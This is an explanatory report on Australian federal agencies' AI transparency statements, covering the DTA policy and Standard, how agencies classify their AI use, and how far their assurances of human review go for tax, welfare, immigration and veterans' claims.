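# What Australian Government AI transparency statements reveal about agencies' use of AI

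## What must agencies disclose about their AI?

An AI transparency statement is a public document in which an Australian Government agency describes how it uses, governs and monitors artificial intelligence (AI). It is usually a short page on the agency's website. Most federal agencies have had to publish one since 28 February 2025, under a policy written by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the government's adviser on digital strategy and standards. The DTA also sets their contents in its Standard for AI transparency statements (the Standard), and since March 2026 it has kept a central register that links to the statements.

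The Standard requires only high-level information, so a statement gives the kinds of AI an agency uses and the areas of work it uses them in. It does not have to list every system. The policy and the Standard have both changed since 2024, so the meaning of some answers depends on which version the agency followed.

### The policy and the bodies it binds

Version 1.1 of the policy took effect on 1 September 2024 with two mandatory requirements. Each agency had to make an official accountable for carrying out the policy, and had to publish a transparency statement within six months, iTnews reported in *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. A few bodies learned of the duty late because administrative problems kept the Digital Transformation Agency from contacting them until 26 March 2025, according to a note in its *Standard for AI transparency statements*. Two of these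 bodies were the national accounting and auditing standards boards, which complied the next day.

Version 2.0 of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency [DTA], 2025) replaced the first version on 15 December 2025. Agencies must still publish a transparency statement, and most of the new requirements concern their internal controls. Agencies must now train all staff in the basics of AI and assess the likely impact of each AI application within the policy's scope before deploying it (DTA, 2026). The first new deadline, for a strategic position on AI adoption, passed on 15 June 2026. The remaining requirements take effect in December 2026.

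The policy is mandatory for all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are government bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, such as departments. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from it, do not have to follow the policy, but the DTA encourages them to. Some, including the national science agency CSIRO and the National Library of Australia, publish transparency statements voluntarily.

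The policy exempts the whole defence portfolio and the bodies of the national intelligence community, such as the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) also exempts the "intelligence role and functions" of three agencies that the policy otherwise binds: the Department of Home Affairs, the Australian Federal Police and AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency. These agencies publish statements but need not cover their intelligence work, so they may use AI for that work even if their statements don't mention it.

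### What counts as AI

Agencies must apply the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the Digital Transformation Agency reproduces alongside *Appendix A* of the policy. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce results, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, that can affect the world outside it. Systems differ in how independently they act and how much they adapt after deployment.

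The key word in the OECD's definition is "infers". A model trained on past cases to detect fraud infers whether each new claim looks fraudulent. A program that rejects every applicant whose income exceeds a set limit only applies a rule written in advance, and agencies generally do not count such rules-based systems as AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) warned that some automated decision-making may fall outside the definition.

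Automated decisions are a sensitive subject in Australia because of Robodebt. Under this scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, largely by averaging their annual income across fortnights. The averaging was fixed arithmetic, so an agency could probably run a similar calculation today without having to mention it in its transparency statement.

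### How agencies classify their use

Agencies classify their AI use by usage pattern and domain. These are the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) labels for what the AI does and for the area of government work in which an agency uses it. The 2024 Standard had four usage patterns. The DTA's current list, in *Appendix D* to the policy, has seven and was online by 15 June 2026.

| Current usage pattern | Label in the 2024 Standard | Example |
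| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-making and administrative action | Decision making and administrative action | Recommending whether a person is eligible for a payment |
| Analytics | Analytics for insights | Forecasting demand for a service |
| Workplace productivity | Workplace productivity | Summarising a meeting |
| Image processing | Image processing | Recognising faces at the border |
| Strategic support | None | Comparing policy options |
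| Workflow automation | None | Routing requests to the right team |
| Coding | None | Writing and testing software |

Some of the new labels split up work that agencies previously had to put under broader labels. In 2024, for example, workplace productivity included managing workflows as well as summarising documents. It now covers only routine support that leaves business processes and administrative outcomes materially unchanged. Software that processes forms or updates records belongs under workflow automation. An agency can therefore add a usage pattern to its statement without adopting any new AI.

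The six domains have kept their names:

- Service delivery, such as a virtual assistant that answers enquiries from the public.
- Compliance and fraud detection, such as a model that estimates the risk that a taxpayer has underpaid.
- Law enforcement, intelligence and security, such as risk assessment at the border.
- Policy and legal, such as the comparison of one piece of legislation with another.
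- Scientific, such as weather and climate modelling.
- Corporate and enabling, such as sorting an agency's own records.

An agency may give one application several labels from either list. For example, a tax risk model might fall under the compliance domain and count as both analytics and decision-making.

The label "decision-making and administrative action" matters most to the public and is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 the DTA defined it to cover both AI that decides with no human involved and AI that guides a human decision maker, assesses a case or makes a recommendation. The current definition covers AI used to "make, or substantially and directly inform," a decision that could affect someone's rights or interests. A reader who sees only the label therefore cannot tell whether an agency's model refuses applications by itself or suggests an outcome to an officer, who then studies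 the file.

The line between decision-making and analytics is also unclear. The DTA's examples of decision-making include risk scoring, case triage and recommendations on which cases to take first, while its examples of analytics include risk analysis and fraud detection. A system that picks out people for investigation could plausibly fit either description, and the agency has to judge whether it informs decisions "substantially and directly". Anyone searching the statements for AI that affects individuals therefore needs to look under analytics as well.

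### What a statement must contain

Under the Standard as it stood on the DTA's website in August 2026, each statement must:

- outline why the agency uses AI, or why it does not;
- classify its current use by usage pattern and by domain;
- state whether the public may directly interact with AI or its outputs, with a brief overview if so;
- state whether AI or its outputs may significantly affect the public, again with a brief overview if so;
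- outline how the agency monitors and maintains its AI systems;
- describe the safeguards that protect staff and the public from harm;
- give an overview of the agency's compliance with the policy;
- provide contact details for enquiries and for reports of AI safety concerns;
- show when the agency last updated it.

Agencies must write the statement in plain language and review and update it at least once a year. They must do so sooner if they significantly change their approach to AI or if anything else materially affects the statement's accuracy.

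The separate items on interaction and impact are new. In 2024 the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Standard for AI transparency statements* had a single item, which covered use where the public might directly interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, "without a human intermediary or intervention". A later version, still online on 11 May 2026, kept the single item but changed its ending to "AI or its outputs without human review". That version probably dates from December 2025, when the DTA revised the Standard along with the policy. The DTA has not given a date for the switch to two items, but stored copies of the page show that it happened between 11 May and 30 August 2026.

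This change affects how to read a "no". Suppose a model flags benefit claims for investigation and an officer checks every flag. Under either of the older wordings, the agency could truthfully answer that it had no such use because an officer reviewed the flags, even if the model largely determined who came under suspicion. Under the current wording, the agency has to consider whether the model's outputs may significantly affect people, even with an officer involved. A "no" in a 2025 statement therefore means, at most, that no AI reached the public without human review, and AI may still have had a significant effect on people.

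Under the new wording, however, agencies no longer have to say whether a human reviews the results, though many will presumably mention human review among their safeguards. The Standard also does not define a significant impact, so two agencies with similar systems could answer differently in good faith.

Agencies do not update their statements as soon as the Standard changes. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the workplace regulator, revised its statement on 24 August 2026, but the copy in the APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026) still has the four original usage patterns and an answer to the older, combined question. Readers will therefore find statements written to different versions of the Standard for some time.

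### Use cases and internal registers

A use case is one specific application of AI, such as scoring accounts for signs of identity theft. The Standard does not require agencies to list their use cases, though they may. If an agency does not publish a list, the public sees only the classifications and brief overviews.

Agencies do have to keep a list for internal purposes. Version 2.0 of the policy gives them until 15 December 2026 to create a use case register, which they must then share with the DTA every six months, as the Digital Transformation Agency set out in *Strategy and oversight*. The minimum contents, which appear in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, are far more specific than anything in a transparency statement. For each use case the agency must record:

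- its name, what the AI does and the business objective behind it;
- the type of technology, and the underlying product where there is one;
- whether the agency is still exploring the use case, operating it or retiring it;
- its usage pattern and domain;
- who is accountable for it;
- its risk rating before and after safeguards.

Accountable officials must also notify the DTA when their agency decides to deploy a use case with a high inherent risk.

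Even this register will leave some uses out. A use falls within the policy's scope if it meets any one of several criteria, including that it could cause more than insignificant harm, that it materially influences administrative decisions, or that it is designed to use personal or sensitive data. Incidental uses such as grammar checkers are out of scope, as is early experimentation that poses no risk of harm and does not commit the agency to anything. An agency may register a general-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot as one complex use case. However, the criterion on administrative decisions applies whether or not a human reviews the output, so the registers should include systems that agencies could omit from their answers under the Standard's older wording.

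Agencies therefore give the most informative record of their AI to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) and publish a summary. The DTA's own *AI transparency statement* likewise gives the categories of its AI use and refers to an internal register for the details.

### The central register of statements

For the first year there was no official list of the statements, and readers had to look for them agency by agency. On 31 March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced a central register, a web page of links arranged by ministerial portfolio, with separate lists for mandatory and voluntary statements. The DTA (2026) counted 94 agencies bound by the Standard, all of which it said had met their publishing obligations, and another 20 that had published voluntarily. Outside researchers have reached other totals: Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis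 of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, counted 174 eligible entities and found 101 statements in November 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *AI Transparency in Practice* identified 30 bodies that had no statement and that the DTA considered out of scope.

The official count covers only whether agencies have published a statement. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), states that each agency is responsible for the content, accuracy and currency of its own statement, and that the DTA "does not validate or endorse individual statements". An agency can therefore be listed with a statement that is out of date or lacks a required item. The DTA briefs accountable officials on how to improve their statements. Lauren Mills, then an acting deputy chief executive of the DTA, called the statements "living documents" at the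 launch, and the DTA said it was still exploring how to make sure agencies keep them current.

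## What do agencies across government say they use AI for?

Apart from the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia and the Department of Home Affairs, agencies mostly declare AI that helps their staff with office work, such as drafting text, summarising documents and taking meeting notes. Most of this falls under the "workplace productivity" usage pattern. Some agencies also declare more specialised uses, such as a chatbot for the national census and software that reads handwritten applications. The agencies differ widely in how much detail they give.

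### Office work and Microsoft Copilot

When agencies name a product, it is usually a version of Microsoft Copilot. Copilot Chat is a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The full Microsoft 365 Copilot, which needs a paid licence, also works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Many agencies first tried the full version in 2024, when the DTA ran a six-month trial with more than 5,700 licences across 56 agencies, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

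Two years later, agencies were at different stages of adopting Copilot. The Australian Electoral Commission said in February 2026 that all its staff could use Copilot Chat, and by August it had finished a trial of the full version, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission*. The tracker is an archive of the statements, begun at the Australian National University. Its *Administrative Review Tribunal* shows that the tribunal, which reviews government decisions, disclosed a Copilot trial in June. The Australian Digital Health Agency was extending its trial in October, according to the tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*.

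The Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* gives much more detail. In the version of 20 October 2026, the department names seven systems. Four are versions of Copilot, including pilots of the full product and of Copilot agents, which staff can set up for particular tasks. The other three are:

- GovAI, a government platform where staff can test AI models;
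- Otter AI, a commercial transcription service that a select group of staff use;
- software that turns scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into text.

The redress scheme compensates people who suffered child sexual abuse in institutions. The department says staff check the converted text against the original application before making any decision. It also uses AI to summarise grant information and to transcribe public hearings and telephone calls. It does not say whose calls these are, so they could include calls from the public.

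### Public chatbots

Some agencies also let staff use public chatbots, usually with limits on what they may enter. The Department of Finance released its internal guidance from March and April 2026 under freedom of information law. The guidance covers both versions of Copilot as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. Which tool staff may use depends on the classification of the data rather than the task. They may enter only unofficial information and non-sensitive official information into the public chatbots, as IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reported.

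Other agencies have different rules on public AI tools. Treasury endorses the two Copilot products and permits some public tools, according to the APS AI Tracker's copy of its statement. It follows guidance on public tools that the DTA published on 13 October 2025. The Attorney-General's Department allows staff to use public tools only with information that is already public, according to its statement in the APS AI Tracker. The Administrative Review Tribunal banned public AI tools altogether in its June 2026 statement. These rules don't show how many staff use the chatbots or how often.

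The government is also building an alternative called GovAI Chat. The Department of Finance's June 2026 briefing, *APS AI PLAN*, describes it as an assistant that gives public servants access to leading AI models and processes their data in Australia. By August, the Electoral Commission had disclosed that selected staff were taking part in a GovAI Chat trial.

### More specialised uses

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025), in the version of 25 August 2026, mostly describes using AI for office work: drafting, summarising, analysis and finding information. The department also uses AI to identify themes in submissions to public consultations. It says it gets consent first and has a person check the results.

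Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the department, tests frontier AI (the most capable models) in secure environments so that it can advise the government on the models' abilities and risks. The rest of the department uses AI as a tool rather than studying it, but the statement places both uses under the same broad usage patterns. The department does not name any products.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics declared a public chatbot in its July 2025 statement for the Census Test, a trial run held that August, as the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Bureau of Statistics* shows. The Bureau's statement of 15 July 2026 describes a chatbot for the August 2026 Census itself. The chatbot draws on a pre-written knowledge base, does not learn from what people type and automatically removes personal details. The Bureau also uses machine learning to assign data to standard classifications,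 the official categories that statisticians use.

Some declared uses are closer to decisions about individuals and businesses. The Department of Veterans' Affairs disclosed in February 2026 that it uses AI to analyse the text of responses in online claims, though staff still decide the claims (APS AI Tracker, *Department of Veterans' Affairs*). The aged care regulator disclosed in March that its AI analytics include regulatory risk models (APS AI Tracker, *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*).

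### Generic and guarded statements

Not every agency describes its specific applications. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry says in its statement of 16 February 2026 that it uses AI in four domains, including scientific work and compliance and fraud detection. It names no products and lists only general functions: automating routine tasks and drafting, summarising documents, finding patterns in data, and categorising documents for storage. Finding patterns in data could mean anything from forecasting crop yields to selecting importers for inspection. The statement meets the requirement to classify AI use, but it would do little to help an importer find out whether AI had played a part in an inspection.

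The Australian Federal Police (AFP) names its technologies but withholds most of their purposes. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police*, in a copy saved on 7 June 2026, contains a list of six capabilities:

| Capability | Status given by the AFP |
| --- | --- |
| Audio transcription | Operational use |
| Language translation | Operational use |
| Optical character recognition (reading text in images) | Operational use |
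| Object recognition | Limited operational use |
| Autonomous 3D mapping | Limited operational use |
| Large language model | Limited general use |

The Australian Federal Police (AFP) lists the AI it currently uses, but only what it considers safe to disclose. It argues that publishing detailed use cases would expose sensitive methods, and it points to oversight bodies, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, that can see classified information. The AFP discloses that it uses object recognition, but not in which investigations or on what kinds of images.

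eSafety, the online safety regulator, raises a different problem because some of its key sentences are in the future tense. It "will use AI to support our regulatory, corporate and operational functions" where this improves efficiency or analysis, for example. That could describe a plan or tools that staff already have. eSafety is clearer about contact with the public, where it says it does not currently deploy AI.

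### Agencies that declare no AI

A few agencies say they do not use AI at all. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information law, says it does not use AI for any regulatory, operational or administrative function. It published its statement on 20 February 2025. The APS AI Tracker's copy, *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, last changed on 3 June 2026 and still included the claim.

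Such claims depend on what an agency counts as AI. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, reviewed the first statements after the February 2025 deadline, which only 60% of agencies bound by the policy had met. It found that one agency said it did not use AI even though its website offered text-to-speech, which reads a page aloud. The firm regards this as AI that does not generate new content, and suspected that some agencies had considered only generative AI.

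The firm did not name the agency, so readers cannot check the example. Text-to-speech is also a borderline case of AI, because modern systems learn from recordings of speech while some older ones follow fixed pronunciation rules. The explanation is still plausible, since generative AI dominated public discussion when agencies wrote their first statements, and an official could easily overlook an older tool inside purchased software. A "no AI" statement is therefore good evidence that an agency has not knowingly adopted a chatbot, but weaker evidence that its software contains no AI.

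### Small agencies on shared systems

Many small agencies rely on a larger department's computer systems, so that department largely determines which AI their staff can use. The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages government debt, gets its technology from Treasury. In its statement in the APS AI Tracker, the office lists Treasury's two endorsed Copilot products and says it works within Treasury's rules on AI.

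The Office of the Special Investigator, which investigates alleged war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan, gives workplace productivity as its main use of AI in its statement of 18 June 2026. It says it receives technology services from the Attorney-General's Department and the Australian Federal Police, and uses AI in line with both agencies' policies. Anyone who wants the detailed rules has to read those agencies' documents as well.

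The Safety, Rehabilitation and Compensation Commission (SRCC), which oversees the federal workers' compensation scheme, has no staff of its own. In its June 2026 statement, the SRCC (2026) refers readers to the statement of Comcare, the agency that provides its systems and secretariat. This is reasonable, but it means there are more statements than separate AI operations.

### What agencies added during 2026

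Agencies usually replace the old text when they update a statement, which makes changes hard to trace. The APS AI Tracker addresses this with a program that visits each statement every day, saves a copy and records any difference from the previous one. It stores the copies in Git, which programmers use to keep every version of their code (Swift, 2025, *APS AI Tracker*). Ben Swift of the Australian National University started the tracker on 11 November 2025, while attending the launch of the government's AI plan for the public service (APS AI Tracker, *About this tracker*).

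By 12 June 2026, the APS AI Tracker held statements from 112 of the 126 agencies on its list and had recorded 436 changes, according to its *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. Many of these changes have nothing to do with new AI. For example, the communications regulator's statement had gone through 11 versions by 13 November, but the tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* lists only three substantive changes. In an important change in June, the regulator began to describe generative AI as something it currently used, having previously described only potential benefits. It also disclosed that it used AI to process and generate images.

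The Department of Social Services made a series of additions, which the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* helps to date:

- In the version of 22 January, it named Copilot, GovAI and Otter AI, where it had previously given a vaguer description of trials.
- In the version of 22 July, it added the pilots of the full Copilot and of Copilot agents, along with the transcription of telephone calls.
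- In the version of 9 September, it added the software for redress applications.

The tracker's summaries up to September do not mention the AI work on grants, so the department probably added it in the October version.

An addition to a statement may reflect new AI or a fuller description of existing AI. The redress software looks like a new use, but at least part of the department's January change was naming tools it already had. The Department of Industry's August rewrite made its statement about 5,700 characters longer, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, but much of the text covers governance and safeguards. The main news in the AFP's October update was a strategy for 2026 to 2028, and the APS AI Tracker's summary of the update mentions no new capability.

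The APS AI Tracker missed the first nine months after the publication deadline, when agencies took much of their wording from one another, as its *Reading the data* acknowledges. Its dates can also be late. It recorded revisions by at least five agencies on 26 February 2026, but Social Services had dated its new version 22 January and the Electoral Commission had dated its own 9 February. The daily record therefore probably had a gap early that year.

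Language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, write the tracker's summaries, which can be wrong. The three summaries for Social Services correctly describe tools that still appear in the department's October statement. However, the tracker's September profile of the department still listed a promise to set performance measures for every AI use case. The tracker's July summary had already recorded that the department removed this promise, and the October statement does not contain it. The summaries are useful for finding changes, but an agency's own text is better evidence.

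### Counting the declared uses

No current public source seems to count how many agencies declare each usage pattern or domain. The DTA's register only links to the statements, and the tracker's June 2026 overview did not count them by category. The nearest figure comes from Pan and colleagues, who found that more than 91% of 101 statements from November 2025 reported on usage patterns. That figure covers any statement that addressed the subject, so one declaring "no AI use" would count.

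Even a complete tally would not measure how much agencies use AI. An agency where ten people have Copilot counts the same as one where ten thousand do, and a single Treasury system can appear in several agencies' statements.

Agencies also apply the labels differently. Social Services says it does not use AI for image processing, yet its redress software uses optical character recognition to read scanned and handwritten documents. The AFP classes that technology as computer vision. Social Services may have classified the software by its purpose, data entry, which is defensible, but a count of agencies that declare image processing would omit this use.

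## Where does AI touch decisions about the public?

Agencies that use AI to support decisions about people or businesses mostly say it scores, sorts or flags cases for officials, who then decide what to do. The Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia and the Department of Home Affairs all say they use AI this way and that humans stay involved, but their assurances differ in scope. The tax office promises a human decision only where the outcome would harm taxpayers' rights, while Services Australia's assurance covers AI but not its other automated systems.

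### Australian Taxation Office

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) published its first statement on 28 February 2025 and updated it on 27 February 2026. A comparison in ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Taxation Office*, an earlier edition of the APS AI Tracker, suggests that the main differences were:

| | 28 February 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage patterns | Analytics for insights; workplace productivity; decision making and administrative action | The same three, plus image processing |
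| Note on administrative action | "we do not use AI for administrative action" | None |
| Domains | Service delivery; compliance and fraud detection; corporate and enabling | The same three, plus law enforcement, intelligence and security |

The note had narrowed a very broad label, so a reader in 2025 could conclude that AI informed the ATO's decisions but did not carry out administrative steps. The ATO does not explain why it removed the note. It may have started using AI for administrative action, or decided that an existing use, perhaps sending payment reminders, belonged in that category. The only example it gives for the new law enforcement domain is analysing data "for intelligence gathering".

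People are most likely to encounter the ATO's AI when they do their tax. When someone fills in a return online, models compare the amounts with those of similar taxpayers and with the person's own earlier returns. If an amount looks unusual, they are prompted to check it before lodging. Taxpayers can ignore the prompt and still decide what to claim, but a cautious person might remove a legitimate deduction because of it.

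The ATO also uses risk models to find possible non-compliance or fraud "for human review", and AI to warn taxpayers about returns that appear to involve identity crime. It does not say whether it tells people when a risk model flags them.

The ATO promises that a human will make any decision that "adversely impacts taxpayers' rights". As worded, the promise applies whether or not AI is involved. But it would allow a computer to make favourable decisions alone, and it may not cover the steps before a decision. For example, choosing a return for closer review arguably doesn't change the taxpayer's rights, even if they then spend weeks finding receipts. Taxpayers can seek a review of the ATO's decisions whatever technology it used.

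### An example: scoring myID accounts

The ATO manages myID, which people use to prove who they are when they log in to government services online. Its February 2026 statement explains how AI helps to find stolen identities:

1. AI scans every myID account and scores the likelihood of identity theft, based on a pre-defined set of inputs.
2. Fraud investigators on the ATO's staff receive the ranked results, along with the factors behind each score.
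3. The investigators review the results, concentrating on accounts with a high risk score, though they can view all of them.
4. The investigators decide whether to suspend an account.

Suppose someone replaces their phone and moves overseas in the same week, and the model treats this as suspicious. (The ATO does not publish the model's inputs.) An investigator sees the high score and the reasons for it, and may recognise an innocent explanation. If not, the owner could lose access to the account. The investigator makes the decision, but might never have looked at the account without the score. The ranking can also cause the opposite error, because an investigator is less likely to look at a stolen account with a low score.

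The ATO labels this system "analytics for insights". The DTA's labels overlap, and although the ATO's choice is defensible, the decision-making label would fit at least as well because the myID scores guide a decision about a particular person.

The ATO's other two worked examples are the tax return prompts, which it also labels as analytics, and image and video editing for its communications, which it labels as workplace productivity. The ATO therefore lists decision-making among its uses of AI but doesn't identify a system in that category.

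### Services Australia

Services Australia delivers Centrelink payments, Medicare and child support. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, dated 10 October 2025, lists decision-making as a pattern of AI use, along with analytics, workplace productivity and image processing. The agency uses AI in three domains, which are service delivery, compliance and fraud detection, and corporate and enabling. Yet it says, "We do not use AI to process claims."

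Both can be true because the agency's list covers "automation and AI" together. According to a companion page, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*, Services Australia uses automation to process "some basic claims that have predictable and repeatable outcomes". Rules-based software that approves such claims fits the decision-making pattern but doesn't count as AI.

AI could also inform decisions other than those on claims. Services Australia says that humans oversee AI in its compliance, auditing and decision-making processes and make the final decisions. AI might, for instance, help staff choose which granted payments to check. The agency does not say whether it declared the decision-making pattern because of its automation, its AI or both.

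The combined statement also makes the assurance about human decisions easy to misread. The assurance applies only to AI, so it does not guarantee that a person looks at a claim processed by rules-based software. The agency adds to the confusion by contrasting automation with AI in some places but including AI in it elsewhere. Its companion page calls ChatGPT and Copilot examples of "adaptive automation", and uses "intelligent automation" for systems that recommend a course of action.

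Even so, Services Australia, whose predecessor ran Robodebt, gives the public information that a statement limited to AI would omit. MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reported that only four of 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions had disclosed doing so.

The statement's substance did not change between November 2025 and May 2026, according to the copies in ANU Cybernetics' *Services Australia*.

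### Department of Home Affairs

Home Affairs is responsible for immigration and includes the Australian Border Force. In its first statement, of February 2025, the department said it used AI to support decision-making, risk management and administrative actions. It described work in four domains:

- In service delivery, AI registered submissions and applications automatically and processed images to help passengers move through the border.
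- In law enforcement, intelligence and security, trained models helped to identify risks, gather intelligence and prevent crime.
- In compliance and fraud detection, AI helped the department to identify information and share it with partners.
- In corporate work, staff explored AI for tasks such as analysing large surveys.

The department did not mention visas in this statement, though the phrase "risk identification" could cover visa applicants. It told a parliamentary inquiry into public sector AI that its uses of AI included visa risk assessment and the detection of fraudulent documents, according to IDM's *From the Border to the Sea, Govt. AI Uptake Revealed*. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* also noted the department's use of AI for "predicting risks in visa program[s]".

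Home Affairs dates its rewritten statement March 2026. The new version had replaced the old one by 1 May, as ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Home Affairs* shows, although the current tracker did not record the change until 28 August. A summary by a language model in the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs* lists several additions:

- SmartGates, the automatic passport gates at airports, which the department says are the only AI the public interacts with directly;
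- predictive models for cargo and security;
- AI that sorts emails;
- Microsoft 365 Copilot;
- a registry of all AI technologies in operation.

The department also now says that no AI system makes administrative decisions or takes actions affecting individuals without human review. IDM reported that SmartGates use AI to match a traveller's face to official documents, then apply fixed rules to the result, and that a person reviews anyone the gate does not let through. On that description, a traveller the gate accepts could enter without an officer checking the match, so whether the department's statement is true of SmartGates depends on what it means by "human review".

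Home Affairs may regard the fixed rules, rather than the AI, as making that decision, or it may not count letting someone through as a decision that needs review. Either reading would fit the new assurance. The gates are harder to reconcile with the February 2025 statement, in which the department said it was embedding human monitoring, verification and intervention "on all AI system-generated outputs". General monitoring of the gates would be a much weaker check than having an officer verify every match.

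It is unclear whether the rewrite kept that older commitment. The tracker's profile of the department still lists it, but it also lists a commitment about the department's AI ethics policy that the tracker's summary of changes records as removed.

If the tracker reproduces the new assurance accurately, the assurance protects "individuals", which may not include a company whose shipment the cargo models select for inspection. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses broader wording in its statement of 25 August 2026, which rules out AI decisions affecting "people or organisations" without human oversight.

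### Claims at Veterans' Affairs

The Department of Veterans' Affairs gives one of the fullest accounts of AI in the handling of claims. In its statement of 29 October 2026, it describes three tools:

- Microsoft AI Builder finds and extracts relevant information from emails, to help staff sort and process claims.
- Semantic Text Analysis, "an advanced form of keyword matching", interprets what people write in their own words when they claim through MyService, the department's online portal.
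- The Claims Document Reader, which is still a pilot, helps staff find and organise information in long claim documents.

The veterans' organisation RSL Queensland supports the pilot, and veterans must consent before they take part. The department says the tool gives no guidance on what a decision should be, and that officials read the evidence themselves rather than relying on what the tool has organised. Having officials read the evidence is a more specific safeguard than a general promise of human oversight, because it addresses the risk that an official never sees a document the AI missed.

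The text analysis is less clear. In August the department described it as supporting "presumptive liability" for certain conditions, according to the APS AI Tracker. Broadly, this means accepting that military service caused a condition without requiring proof in the individual case. The October statement no longer includes that description, from which veterans could learn how the tool might affect a claim. Earlier in 2026, DVA said that the algorithm "does not process any personal information". That is hard to reconcile with a tool that analyses claimants' answers, unless the department first removes anything that could identify them.

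Veterans' Affairs classifies its AI as analytics and workplace productivity, and does not declare the decision-making pattern. As with myID, the omission is debatable, because the tools help staff sort and analyse individual claims. The tracker lists the pattern as added in February and dropped in August. The February entry was probably inferred from the text, because the department did not classify its AI under the DTA's scheme until August.

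The department strengthened its main assurance in October. It had previously ruled out AI decisions made "without appropriate human oversight", and now says that it "does not and will not use AI to make decisions". However, it excludes "basic automation" from the AI policy, so the new assurance does not cover rules-based systems that support its decisions.

### IP Australia's trade mark checker

IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, offers the public a free tool called TM Checker. A business enters a name or logo, and the tool makes an initial check of whether the mark is distinctive enough and whether it is too similar to an existing one. Marks are most often rejected for failing on these points, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trade Mark Checker simplifies IP for business*.

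The tool first cleans up the image and detects any text and objects in it. A vision model that IP Australia has retrained then assesses the image against the agency's criteria, while language software assesses the words. Users ran about 760,000 checks between May 2022 and July 2025. In a March 2025 survey, 87% of customers were satisfied, but satisfaction does not show how often the tool's results matched the outcome of a formal application. IP Australia was still working to improve the tool's accuracy.

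TM Checker could affect who applies for a trade mark, even though it does not decide applications. A small business that gets a discouraging result may give up on a name that an examiner would have accepted, and it would then have no official decision to challenge.

IP Australia uses other AI tools closer to the official decision. Its *Celebrating AI modernisation this Innovation Month* describes language models that help classify trade marks and find earlier ones during examination. The agency says it uses AI and automated decision-making under human oversight.

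### Assurances that changed in 2026

Several other agencies changed their promises to the public during 2026. According to the tracker's summaries, most of these changes allow more use of AI.

The Department of Education used to promise that the public would not deal with a chatbot, and it banned combining AI with automated decision-making programs. In April 2026 it replaced these commitments with a statement that it did not use AI for automated decision-making and that staff made all decisions, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*. In October it changed the wording to say that it does not use AI to make "final decisions".

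The word "final" allows AI to assess a case or recommend an outcome, and the department now declares the decision-making pattern of AI use. Its new examples include flagging anomalies for staff to review and administrative support for recruitment. It also says that it currently operates no AI service that interacts directly with the public, but it does not renew its earlier promise.

In June, the Australian Communications and Media Authority narrowed its assurance about its use of AI. It had said it did not plan to use AI in services that the public might interact with or be significantly affected by. It now says only that it does not currently deploy AI "in direct interactions with the public", as the APS AI Tracker recorded. The new wording could allow an internal tool that ranks complaints, which the old wording might have ruled out.

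The regulator added a promise that AI will not make final regulatory or enforcement decisions without accountable human judgement. It also added the decision-making pattern, but the tracker's profile lists all of the regulator's declared AI under corporate work, including software development. The pattern therefore probably does not refer to decisions about broadcasters or telephone companies.

The body that provides corporate services to the Federal Court and other federal courts disclosed new AI trials in its statement of 15 September 2026. If it adopts the uses it is trialling, they would fall under the decision-making pattern and the service delivery domain, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Federal Court of Australia*. The body also added "currently" to its assurance that it does not use AI that the public may interact with or be significantly affected by. The statement does not cover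 judges' use of AI in deciding cases.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner made the largest change. On 23 October the APS AI Tracker recorded a rewrite of the office's transparency statement that removed its claim to use no AI. The office now says it uses AI to summarise and categorise material in its regulatory and case work, and is testing tools that identify regulatory risks. It says it does not use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions.

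### Declared uses by domain

The table lists declared AI uses that come close to decisions about the public. Services Australia, Veterans' Affairs and Education do not say which domain each use belongs to, so the table assigns their uses to domains by the kind of work involved.

| Domain | Declared use | Agency and version | Human role, according to the agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service delivery | Processing passengers' images | Home Affairs, February 2025 | Monitoring and verification of all outputs |
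| Service delivery | Sorting claims and analysing their text | Veterans' Affairs, 29 October 2026 | Staff decide claims |
| Compliance and fraud detection | Scoring myID accounts | ATO, 27 February 2026 | Investigators decide on suspension |
| Compliance and fraud detection | Assisting with compliance and audits | Services Australia, 10 October 2025 | Humans make final decisions |
| Compliance and fraud detection | Flagging anomalies | Education, in the APS AI Tracker, October 2026 | Staff review the flags |
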